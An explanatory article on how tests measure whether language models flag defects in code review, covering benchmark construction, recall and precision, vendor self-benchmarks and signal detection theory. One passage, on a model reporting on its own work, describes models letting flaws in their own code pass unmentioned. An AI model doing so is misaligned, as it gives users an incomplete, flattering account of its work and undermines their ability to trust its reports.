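# Whether language models flag defects in the code they review, and how to tell a real change in behaviour from a test artefact

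## Code review by language models, and what it means to flag a defect

Code review is the practice of reading a change to a computer program before the change is added to it. Traditionally, a colleague of the author checks the change for mistakes and leaves comments, and the author then revises the code or argues back. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this reading as well. A good reviewer should catch defects, which are faults that make code behave wrongly, insecurely or unreliably. Matters of style, such as a clumsy variable name, don't count as defects. A model flags a defect when it tells the user, in its review or report, that this specific defect exists. Whether it does so depends on whether it can find the defect, whether it chooses to report it, and what it has been asked to do in that product or test.

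On GitHub and similar platforms, reviewers work on pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that an author submits for review before they are merged into the codebase. A pull request contains the diff (the lines added and removed), a title, and a description of what the change is for. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI reviewers, formally defines the reviewer's input as the pull request and the codebase before the change, and its output as a set of comments that each explain a problem and propose a concrete fix. In practice, the model is often given less. The simpler of the two reviewers tested in the paper received only the diff and the description.

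Suppose a pull request adds average customer ratings to the pages of an online shop. One new line divides the sum of a product's ratings by the number of ratings. If nobody has rated the product yet, that number is zero and the page crashes. A useful comment would point to the line, explain the division by zero, and offer a version that checks for zero ratings first. A remark that the calculation looks "a bit fragile" would not count as a flag, because the author would not learn what goes wrong.

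### How much code models now write

Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. It also reported that the daily volume of code per engineer in July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Both figures warrant caution. The filing does not define "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the word could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

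An older figure is more clearly defined. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of lines merged to production was over 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders had already publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The step from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a difference in what Anthropic counts, and it would be rash to read it as four months of growth.

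Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, and that human developers review the generated code. By October 2026 Pichai was calling the percentage "like meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches (Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). He prefers other measures, and said in an interview covered by Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* that engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back a third fewer in the four weeks after Google introduced its Argon system. A rollback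 reverses a change that has already gone in, often because of a bug, so the drop in rollbacks is at least indirect evidence about defects that got past review. But Mint cautions that the timing does not establish how much of the improvement AI caused, and four weeks is too short to reveal bugs that take months to surface.

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers submit more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. After running this reviewer on past changes, the company estimated that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its consumer website. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so a third is a respectable share, though the other two thirds would still have gone through.

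### Four steps to a flag

Four things have to happen before a flag reaches the user. The model examines the relevant code, notices the defect, judges it worth mentioning, and says so. In the shop example, each of them can fail separately:

- The code that sets the number of ratings to zero for new products may sit in a file outside the diff. If the model never opens that file, it has little chance of knowing that zero can occur.
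- The model may have both files in front of it and fail to connect them.
- It may register the problem and leave it out, because it is unsure, or because a crash on a few new pages seems minor. How sure or how worried a model must be before it flags something is its reporting threshold.
- It may have settled on mentioning the crash and then write a summary that omits it, for instance because the instructions allow only three comments.

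"Notices" and "judges" are shorthand here for steps that testers infer from the reasoning a model writes before its answer or from its replies to follow-up questions.

The usual measure of a reviewer is recall, the share of the defects known to be present that it flags. If a test contains 20 known defects and the reviewer flags 12, recall is 60%. Recall looks only at the end of the chain, and this makes it a poor guide to what went wrong inside. Take 1,000 defects. Let the model examine the relevant code for 90% of them, notice 80% of the defects in the code it has examined, and report 70% of those it has noticed, with judging and saying rolled into one step for simplicity. It examines the code for 900, notices 720 and reports 504:

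0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

Now let a new version of the model score 0.36. The table has three ways to get there.

| | Examines | Notices | Reports | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| New version, reports less | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| New version, notices less | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| New version, examines less | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Each case needs a different remedy. A model that reports fewer of the defects it detects may need only a different instruction. A model that detects fewer defects has become a weaker reviewer, and instructing it to report more will not recover the ones it missed. A model that examines less of the code may need better search tools or the missing files. Telling these cases apart requires further measurement. Signal-detection measures, for example, separate a reviewer's reporting threshold from its ability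 to distinguish defective code from sound code.

Published results have the same ambiguity. Pereira and colleagues ran two 2025 OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source project. In every setup, recall was higher for high-severity bugs than for less severe ones. Serious bugs may be easier to notice, or the models may have noticed the minor ones too and left them out as not worth a comment, which many developers would welcome. The recall figures are consistent with both explanations. For memory bugs, where recall was zero in every setup, the failure was more plausibly in the examining step, because, as the paper notes, such bugs usually show up in traces of the running program, which the models did not have. The evidence for this is thin, since about 80% of the bugs in the set are structural, leaving few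 in the other categories.

### Three situations

Whether a model has failed to flag a defect depends on what the user asked for. The clearest case is a request to review someone else's code. The task is then to find defects, so a model that doesn't mention a division by zero has failed, unless the user asked for another kind of comment.

In a second situation, the user asks for something else, such as translating the shop's product page into Spanish, and the faulty line is in the same file. The model may not examine the line closely, and it has some reason to stick to the translation, since many users dislike assistants that stray from the task. Most users would still want to hear about a fault that could cause a crash. Researchers study this case with disclosure tests, which check whether a model mentions a flaw that nobody asked it to look for.

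Finally, a model reports on its own work. It has written the rating feature and now tells the user whether the feature is finished. Flagging the defect means admitting that it is not. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, it said that in its evaluations the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without mentioning them. The announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates. The ratio would be the same for a fall from 40% to 10% as for a fall from 4% to 1%, but the two would matter very differently to a user. The result also does not necessarily carry over to the other two situations, because a model could become much more candid about its own code without getting better at reviewing a stranger's pull request.

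### The terms of measurement

The harness is everything around the model in a test or product: the system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see), the tools, the files supplied, the filters and the output format. Two review products can run on the same model and differ in all of these. One might give the model only the diff and post every comment, while the other lets the model open any file and deletes comments rated as minor.

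*CR-Bench* shows how much the harness matters. In a single pass, GPT-5.2 flagged 27.0% of the known bugs. In a loop that told it to look again for bugs it had missed, it flagged 32.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 18.4% to 27.6%, so the small model in the loop did about as well as the large one in a single pass. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that the models were equally good at finding bugs. Pereira and colleagues also found that the loop lowered the ratio of useful to useless comments, from 5.1 to 2.0 for GPT-5.2 and from 2.9 to 0.9 for GPT-5-mini.

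A reviewer that flags every line would score well on recall alone, so testers also measure precision, the share of the reviewer's flags that are correct. If six of ten flags point to real defects, precision is 60%. A flag counts as correct if it matches the test's ground truth, the list of defects that the test treats as present, so even a decent reviewer can have low precision when the list is short. GPT-5.2's precision in the single pass was 3.6%, but each pull request in the set has one listed bug, and the formula divides by all comments, including sound advice about other matters. The model judge in the experiment (a language model that grades another model's output) rated 84% of the same comments as useful.

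The false-alarm rate is the share of defect-free code samples on which the reviewer flags a defect. If it flags something in 5 of 50 defect-free samples, the rate is 10%. This differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on how common defects are. Suppose a reviewer with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 pull requests, with at most one defect and one flag in each. If 500 are defective, it raises 250 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 83%. If only 50 are defective, the same reviewer raises 25 correct flags and 95 false ones, and its precision drops to 21%.

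A test artefact is a score difference that disappears or reverses when the tester changes features of the test that are irrelevant to the claim. Suppose a scoring program accepts only comments that give a line number in a fixed field. A new model gives the line number in its prose instead, so the program counts all its flags as misses. The apparent drop in bug-finding disappears when the tester fixes the format check.

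### Model, instructions or chance

The main difficulty is telling why a new model flags fewer defects than the old one. The cause may be the model itself, its instructions, or chance.

Two equally good models can score differently by chance. The software that runs a language model usually picks each next word with some randomness, so the same model can flag a defect on one run and miss it on the next. Scores also depend on which defects happen to be in the test. With 100 defects per model, drawn separately, the gap between 0.50 and 0.36 has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and equally good models would show a gap that wide in roughly one comparison in twenty. With 1,000 defects the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. In *CR-Bench*, GPT-5.2 found 57 of 174 bugs with the loop and 47 without it. Treated as two separate samples, the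 difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 5, so this result alone could well be noise. However, GPT-5-mini also gained from the loop, by a wider margin, and both setups reviewed the same pull requests, so a bug-by-bug comparison could be more precise than this rough calculation.

The effect of instructions is harder to rule out than chance, because repeating the test does not help. Suppose a tester gives an old model and a new one code containing 1,000 defects and tells both to report only serious problems. In each of ten runs, the old model flags about 50% of the defects and the new one about 36%. The tester then changes the instruction to "report every defect you find, however small", and both models flag 60%. The original difference is real, and a company whose product uses the original prompt has good reason to worry about it, but it does not generalise to other prompts.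 It is evidence that the new model holds back more when told to report only serious problems, since that claim specifies the instruction. If the tester takes it as evidence that the new model finds fewer bugs, it is a test artefact, because it disappeared when the instruction changed.

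## How tests of AI code reviewers are built and scored

To test an AI code reviewer, the tester takes a set of pull requests, lists the defects in them, runs the reviewer, decides which of its comments match the list, and computes a few percentages as scores. The tester's choices at these steps can change the scores by more than the difference between two models' scores.

### Choosing the pull requests

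Most tests draw on public GitHub projects, where the code, the review discussion and the later history can all be inspected. *CR-Bench* starts from SWE-bench, a widely used coding test that gives a model a real bug report from a Python project and asks it to write the fix. Pereira and colleagues looked for the pull request that had introduced each bug and gave that to the reviewer instead. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the same test, reports that this conversion reduced SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks to 584, and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, to 174. The published scores come from these 174 tasks. More than half of them belong to two projects, the web framework Django and the algebra library SymPy, so the scores are mostly evidence about mature Python libraries.

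Another drawback of public code is that language models train on it, so a model may have already seen the bug report and the fix, and recognise the bug instead of finding it. Kilo, a company with its own review tool, points out that leading models had memorised SWE-bench's reference fixes. This is a particular problem when comparing an old model with a new one, because the new model has usually trained on later data and can score higher without reviewing any better.

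*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, a test of code reviews that run over several rounds. The test includes only merged pull requests whose authors revised the code in response to reviewers, and excludes any later found to have introduced a bug. These filters give cleaner data, but they also remove the cases in which human reviewers are known to have missed something, which is where an AI reviewer would be most useful.

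### Where the list of defects comes from

*CR-Bench* gets its ground truth by tracing fixed bugs back to their origin. For each fix, Pereira and colleagues ran git blame on the lines that the fix replaced, to find which earlier change had last touched each one. They then looked up the pull request behind each change and kept the fix only if all the lines led to a single pull request. A language model also screened out fixes that it judged unrelated to a preventable bug, and wrote a short description of each remaining defect.

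One of the resulting tasks concerns the Django code that turns web addresses in text into links. To strip punctuation from the end of an address, the code measured the length of a decoded copy and applied it to the original, where some characters take up more space, so stray characters ended up outside the link. A reviewer passes this task if one of its comments on the original pull request identifies this mistake.

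Traced defects are real, in that programmers wrote them and they got past review. But the list can contain only defects that someone later noticed and fixed, and the single-pull-request rule excludes those caused by two changes together. Forgotten checks are probably underrepresented too, because a fix that only adds lines leaves no old line to trace with git blame. Tracing is also why each pull request has only one listed defect.

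The screening step is also loose. Its prompt defines a preventable bug roughly as incorrect behaviour that an earlier change introduced. This separates bug fixes from new features, but it doesn't establish that a careful reader could have seen the bug in the diff. Some of the 174 defects may be impossible to find from the diff alone, so a reviewer with 33% recall may have found more than a third of the defects it could have found.

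A tester can instead inject defects into sound code. Qodo, which sells a code review product, describes such a test in *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*. Qodo took 100 merged pull requests that had needed no quick follow-up fix. A language model inserted violations of each project's coding rules, then added one to three functional bugs per pull request. The final list has 580 issues. Qodo argues that tracing usually yields one bug per change and ignores code quality, whereas injection works at any scale and on any codebase, including private ones. Models also cannot have memorised the injected bugs, because those bugs did not exist before.

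Bugs invented by a model may be easier to spot than the ones people write, or simply different. Recall on Qodo's full list also mixes finding defects with checking house rules. Each of its 100 pull requests has at most three injected bugs, so no more than 300 of the 580 issues can be injected bugs. Most of the others are presumably rule violations, which by design leave the code's behaviour intact. An injected list can also be incomplete, because the original code may have had faults of its own. Qodo added the ones its checkers noticed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 test items, explicitly limits its list to the planted errors.

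Expert annotation takes the most work. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and extracted 391 issues from human reviewers' GitHub comments. Six language models then reviewed the same code, and 80 software engineers checked the models' 2,145 comments, which added 1,114 issues for a total of 1,505. About three quarters of the verified issues were missing from the original human reviews. A test that used only those reviews as ground truth would have marked a model wrong for raising the missing issues.

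Expert checking has its own bias. Zhang and colleagues scored five models on *AACR-Bench*, all of which were among the six that proposed issues for it, so the list of issues leans towards what those models tend to notice. A later model with different strengths could find real defects that none of them proposed, which would lower its precision score.

Human review comments can also be wrong. *CRJudgeBench* (2026), a collection of 1,199 review comments for testing whether a judge can spot bad ones, includes incorrect comments by human reviewers among its 435 untrustworthy examples. For MCR-Bench, Zheng and colleagues used a language model to extract the issues that reviewers had raised. To guard against errors, they kept a task only if three runs of the extraction agreed, and two developers then verified the result. However, about 65% of the issues in MCR-Bench concern documentation, layout,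 code structure or missing tests. These are reasonable for a reviewer to raise, but most are not defects in the sense of code that behaves wrongly.

### Running the reviewer

The tester next gives each pull request to the reviewer and collects its comments. In *CR-Bench-v2*, four models reviewed the code both in a single pass and in the loop. Pereira and colleagues also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, by copying the pull requests into a private GitHub account and calling it there. Qodo ran each commercial tool on its default settings. This is a fair way to compare what customers get, but it is weak evidence of which underlying model is best at finding bugs, because the defaults also reflect each vendor's decision about how much to report. Scores can also depend heavily on the harness. In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the same model scored more than twice as high on *AACR-Bench*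 in one harness as in another.

### Matching comments to defects

A person or program must then decide whether a comment describes a listed defect. Older tests compared the comment's wording with that of a reference comment, which works badly because there are many ways to describe the same bug. Four experienced developers labelled a sample of comments, and Zheng and colleagues measured how closely several automatic methods agreed with those labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two standard measures of word overlap scored 0.21 and 0.27. A language model used to judge, for each listed defect, whether the comments had identified it scored between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the model.

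Model judges are now the usual choice. The judge in *CR-Bench* sorts each comment into one of three classes:

- A bug hit identifies the listed defect or relates directly to it.
- A valid suggestion makes a sound point about something else.
- Noise is incorrect, irrelevant or of no practical use.

The judge's prompt contains the description of the known bug, the names of the files that the fix changed, and the comment, but not the code. That may be enough to recognise a bug hit, since the judge can compare the comment with the bug description. It is a weak basis for calling a comment a valid suggestion, because a confident but false claim about unseen code can look just like a true one. The judge is also instructed to label a comment as noise only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, which pushes doubtful comments into the valid class.

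In the revised paper, three judges scored identical sets of comments. For GPT-5-mini in a single pass, the share of useful comments (bug hits plus valid suggestions) was 95.5% when GPT-5.4 judged, 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Recall for the same comments varied much less, from 21.3% to 25.9%, but the choice of judge can still change which model has higher recall. With the loop, GPT-5.2's recall was four points higher than GPT-5-mini's when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged, but about three points lower with either of the other judges.

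Human experts disagree about the labels too. Three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments, and any two of them agreed on between 48% and 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 71.7%, so it was about as reliable as a single expert. Most of its errors labelled bug hits as valid suggestions, which would make recall look slightly too low. But 60 comments from one reviewing system are limited evidence that the judge is reliable on all the others.

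Some testers score findings without a model judge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* gives a finding three points for naming the exact line of a planted error, up to four for shared keywords and one for the right type of error. A finding with at least two points counts as a match. The rule is transparent and always gives the same answer, but a comment on the right line counts as a match even if it describes a different problem.

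*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) scores review comments by running code. A coding agent revises the program as the comment suggests, and the comment counts as useful if the revised program passes a test written to capture the human reviewer's concern. This check is closer to what matters in practice, but it can reject a good comment. In one example, the human reviewer preferred a different type of text field, while the tool proposed a longer maximum length for the existing field. The test checked for the new field type, so the tool got no credit even though its comment was about the same problem.

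Tests therefore differ in what they count as a caught defect. Suppose a reviewer of the online shop's code correctly describes the division by zero that crashes the page when a product has no ratings, but gives the wrong line number. This is a bug hit under the *CR-Bench* rule. Qodo requires both the right description and the right location, so it would score the same comment as a miss and a false positive.

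### Recall, precision and F1

Once each comment has a label, the arithmetic is simple:

Recall = listed defects that the reviewer flagged ÷ all listed defects

Precision = comments that match a listed defect ÷ all comments

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average is 50%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a team that would rather read ten useless comments than ship one security hole.

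Suppose a reviewer makes 10 comments on code with 8 listed defects. Four comments each match a different listed defect, three describe real defects missing from the list, and three are wrong. Measured against the list, the reviewer has 50% recall (4 of 8), 40% precision (4 of 10) and an F1 of 44%. But 7 of the 10 comments are correct, so its true precision is 70%.

True recall is harder to determine. If the three extra defects were the only omissions, the reviewer would have found 7 of 11 defects, or 64%. If the code also contained five defects that nobody had found, recall would be 7 out of 16, or 44%. An incomplete list makes precision look too low, but it can make recall look either too high or too low. It also penalises a thorough reviewer more than a cautious one, because the thorough reviewer comments on more things that aren't on the list.

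Even a long list of known issues can be incomplete, so correct comments may be scored as wrong. On *AACR-Bench*, five models that received only the diff, title and description had recall between 27% and 47% and precision between 6% and 11%. Yet the engineers who built the list had accepted about half of the model comments they checked. Those comments came from more elaborate review systems, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that large suggests that some of the comments scored as wrong were correct. Zhang and colleagues concede that a fully comprehensive list isn't achievable at present.

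*CR-Bench-v2* addresses this problem by dropping precision and F1. It reports recall, the share of known defects caught, and the share of comments that are useful. Correct comments about unlisted defects therefore no longer lower the score. However, the results depend more on the judge, since usefulness is the measure on which the three judges disagreed so widely.

### Scores on CR-Bench and MCR-Bench

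The *CR-Bench-v2* results below are averages over the three judges, in percent.

| Reviewer | Recall, single pass | Recall, loop | Useful comments, single pass | Useful comments, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4 | 33.7 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0 | 21.6 | 64.5 | 68.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1 | – | 78.0 | – |

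The best systems caught about a third of the known defects. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and none could run code or open other files, so the table does not measure what the strongest reviewers can do now. The results for Gemini Code Assist show why usefulness should be read alongside recall. The judges considered most of its comments worthwhile, but the comments rarely concerned the bug that later had to be fixed.

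All four models had higher recall with the loop. In a bug-by-bug comparison, GPT-5-mini's gain is statistically significant under all three judges and GPT-5.2's under none. The revision reverses the first version's finding that the loop made comments less useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, GPT-5.2's share of useful comments fell from 83.6% to 66.1% with the loop in the first version, but rose from 81.7% to 89.5% in the revision. GPT-5.2's recall barely changed between the versions, so the claim that searching harder produces more noise now looks much less secure than the recall figures.

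MCR-Bench has 2,269 tasks, each with at least two rounds of review. The reviewer sees the current changes and the earlier discussion. It has to identify the defects and say whether each is new, still open, resolved or back again. Zheng and colleagues report these overall scores for finding the defects, in percent:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 55.1 |
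| GPT-5.2 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1 | 54.1 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 47.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.0 | 34.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 45.9 | 34.1 | 35.7 |

The F1 values are lower than the overall precision and recall would give, presumably because Zheng and colleagues computed F1 for each task and then averaged the results.

They conclude that Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2 have low recall because they make conservative predictions. The table shows the low recall, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the predictions are conservative. A model that holds back its doubtful flags should lose recall and gain precision, because doubtful flags are more often wrong, yet these two models have the lowest precision as well as the lowest recall. They may be cautious, but they also seem to be worse at telling which issues are real. DeepSeek V3.2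 looks more like a conservative model, with the highest precision in the table and middling recall. Part of Qwen3 Max's result may be due to a technical failure, since its recall is 14% on C# and between 37% and 41% on the other four languages.

Some errors arise only when a review runs over several rounds. Of the false positives, 32.5% were defects that the developer had already fixed and the model raised again. Of the misses, 25.1% were unfixed defects that the model stopped tracking, and 6.5% occurred because the model accepted the developer's assurance without checking the code.

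GPT-5.2's recall was 29% in a single pass on CR-Bench, 47% on AACR-Bench with similar input, and 56% on MCR-Bench. These figures don't measure performance on the same task, because the tests differ in what they count as an issue and how they match comments. On MCR-Bench, a model can also score by repeating an open issue that a human reviewer has already raised in the discussion.

### When vendors test their own products

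Companies that sell AI reviewers also publish tests, and they have a commercial interest in the results. Jai (2026), in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, surveyed the vendor tests published as of February 2026. Jai writes for DeepSource, and discloses at the start that it also sells a review tool and publishes its own test.

| Vendor | Test set | Vendor's own score |
|---|---|---|
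| Greptile | 50 pull requests, 5 projects | 82% recall |
| Augment Code | 50 pull requests, same 5 projects | 59% F1 |
| Propel | Augment's set | 64% F1 |
| Qodo | 100 pull requests, 580 issues | 60.1% F1 |
| Macroscope | 118 bugs, 45 projects | 48% detection rate |
| Entelligence | 67 bugs, Greptile's 5 projects | 47.2% F1 |

Every vendor's product came first in that vendor's own test. The sharpest contrast is in Greptile's results. Greptile reported 82% for its product, but the product scored 45% in Augment's evaluation on the same five projects.

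Jai objects that 50 pull requests are too few, and the margins are indeed wide, but chance is probably not the main problem. Greptile reported a lead of 24 percentage points over the next tool. If the results are treated as two separate samples of 50, the difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a lead that large. The design of the test is a likelier explanation. According to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, Greptile counts whether a tool catches one target bug per pull request and does not penalise unrelated false alarms, while Augment added further issues to the list by manual review. Such choices can change a score without anyone cheating. A tool that catches 41 of 50 listed bugs scores 82%, but the same comments score 46% if the list grows to 90 and they cover none of the additions.

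The vendors' reasons for their designs are often sensible. The bugs in Greptile's test come from real fixes. Qodo wanted more issues per pull request and a test of coding rules as well as bugs. Qodo also argues that recall matters more than precision, because a vendor can filter out weak comments afterwards but cannot recover defects the tool missed. Baz, another vendor, optimises for precision, arguing that teams ignore a noisy reviewer. Both arguments have merit, but each vendor favours the measure on which it reports the best result.

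An outside test helps only partly. Code Review Bench, from the company Martian, has an offline part with 50 pull requests and 173 known issues, and an online part based on how developers respond to review tools on public projects. CodeRabbit reports ranking first among ten tools by F1 in the online part. Baz reports ranking first by precision, and Kilo reports ranking first among open-source tools for every weighting of precision against recall. These claims can all be true because they use different measures or compare different groups of tools. Qodo objects that the offline part builds on methods developed by Qodo's competitors.

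The online part uses recent pull requests, so tools cannot have memorised them in training, as CodeAnt AI notes. Precision in this part is instead the share of comments that lead to a code change, so it falls when a developer ignores a correct warning and rises when a developer accepts a pointless edit. The tools also work on different projects, so a tool whose customers respond to every comment has an advantage unrelated to finding defects.

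## Telling the ability to find a defect from the willingness to report it

When a reviewer's recall falls, signal detection theory can help show whether the reviewer has become worse at finding defects or only less willing to report them. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals. It describes each reviewer with two numbers. Discriminability, written d′ and read "d prime", measures how well the reviewer tells defective code from sound code. The criterion, written c, is the reporting threshold, and a higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before it flags anything.

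### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a model reads one function at a time and says whether it contains a defect. The theory treats everything the model picks up about a function as a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for a defect. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, which applies the theory to airport security, calls this quantity the decision variable. Sound code can also produce some evidence, for example when a correct loop is written in an unusual way, and some defects look harmless. A plot of the evidence for many functions would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for defective code further to the right. The model flags a function when the evidence exceeds its threshold.

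Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width). At d′ = 0, the curves coincide and the model does no better than chance. At d′ = 2, a model with its threshold midway between the two centres flags 84% of the defective functions and 16% of the sound ones.

Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but the flags reveal how far apart the curves must be. The calculation needs the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, which is the share of defective samples that the model flags. A function called z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has the stated share of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) wrote a standard guide, *Calculation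 of signal detection theory measures*, are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The formulas for d′ and the criterion both follow from the two curves. If the sound-code curve is centred at 0 and the threshold is at t, the false-alarm rate is the share of that curve above t, so t = −z(false-alarm rate). The defective-code curve is centred at d′, and the hit rate is the share of it above t, so t − d′ = −z(hit rate). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). The criterion is t − d′/2, the signed distance from the midpoint of the two centres to the threshold. It is positive for a reluctant reviewer and negative for an eager one.

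A test has to include sound code to separate ability from willingness. Defective samples alone give only a hit rate, and one number cannot determine both the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold. The sound samples should resemble the defective ones, ideally as corrected versions of the same functions. Otherwise a model could score well by detecting some other difference, such as length.

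### A worked example

Take 100 defective and 100 sound samples, an old model, and two candidates to replace it, B and C.

| | Flags among 100 defective | Flags among 100 sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Model B | 60 | 12 | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| Model C | 60 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

For the old model, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 and c = −½ (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16.

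B and C both have 60% recall, so a test with only defective code would show the same decline in both from the old model. B still tells defective from sound code about as well as the old model did. Only its threshold for reporting has risen, so it catches 20 fewer defects but also raises 18 fewer false alarms. C also catches 20 fewer defects but raises as many false alarms as before, so its ability to tell defective from sound code has fallen.

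C's criterion has also changed, from −0.16 to 0.14, although the model is no less likely to flag sound code. The criterion changes because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, which moves when the curves move closer together. A change in c is therefore easiest to interpret when d′ has stayed the same.

The difference between B and C matters in practice because new instructions may recover B's lost hits. If only a model's threshold changes, each setting gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and these pairs form the model's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If B used a threshold low enough to flag 30 of the 100 sound samples, as the old model does, it would flag about 82 of the defective ones. C would have to flag about 53 sound samples to get back to 80 hits.

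F1 would not have revealed this. On these 200 samples it is 76% for the old model, 70% for B and 63% for C, so B looks clearly worse than the old model. F1 can also make a model look better when it isn't. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that assesses building damage, warns that on a benchmark with many positive cases, a low threshold can raise recall, accuracy and F1 while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

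A quicker check is whether the hit and false-alarm rates moved in the same direction. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), on models that apply a user's stored preferences where they don't belong, notes that a change in bias tends to move both rates the same way, whereas a loss of sensitivity tends to lower hits and raise false alarms.

With 100 samples of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2. If the models reviewed separate samples, the gap in d′ between the old model and C is a little over two standard errors, which is decent evidence that C lost ability. B's threshold shifted by more than four standard errors, which is stronger evidence of a real change. The evidence that B's ability is unchanged is fairly weak, because the data are also compatible with its d′ being half a point higher or lower. Showing that two models are equally able takes a much larger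 test.

### When the curves have different widths

The formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide. This is doubtful for code, because defects range from glaring to nearly invisible, which would spread out the evidence for defective samples. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the assumption on three language models over 168,000 trials of telling true from false answers to factual questions. If the widths are equal, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) should give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84, and were lowest for the models trained to follow instructions.

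Suppose the slope for the old model is 0.6. If that model became more cautious until it flagged only 12 sound samples, it would flag 67 defective ones, and its calculated d′ would rise from 1.37 to 1.63 without any change in ability. B flagged only 60, so it would look slightly weaker than the old model, although a difference of seven samples could easily be chance. Small differences in d′ between models with very different thresholds are therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability. It is safer to measure several points for each model and compare the whole curves, for instance by the area under them.

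Testers can also check whether the theory fits their model. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were by humans or by AI, while reversing the order of the two answer options and telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory holds, both changes should move the criterion and leave d′ the same. A tester could do the same with code by changing the stated share of defective samples. Temperature is not a suitable setting for this check, because Cacioli found that raising it, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both sensitivity and the criterion.

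A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of 0% makes z infinite. The usual correction adds half a flag to the count and one sample to the total, so 100 hits out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction to refusals, counting a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. The correction makes the calculation possible, but the tester still can't know how far the model's true ability lies above the highest score the test can give.

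### Reviews with several defects

A pull request can contain several defects or none, and the reviewer can leave any number of comments, so a real review rarely consists of one yes-or-no verdict per function. If a tester records only whether the reviewer flagged the pull request, a comment on the wrong line of a defective pull request counts as a hit, even though the reviewer missed the real defect and reported one that doesn't exist.

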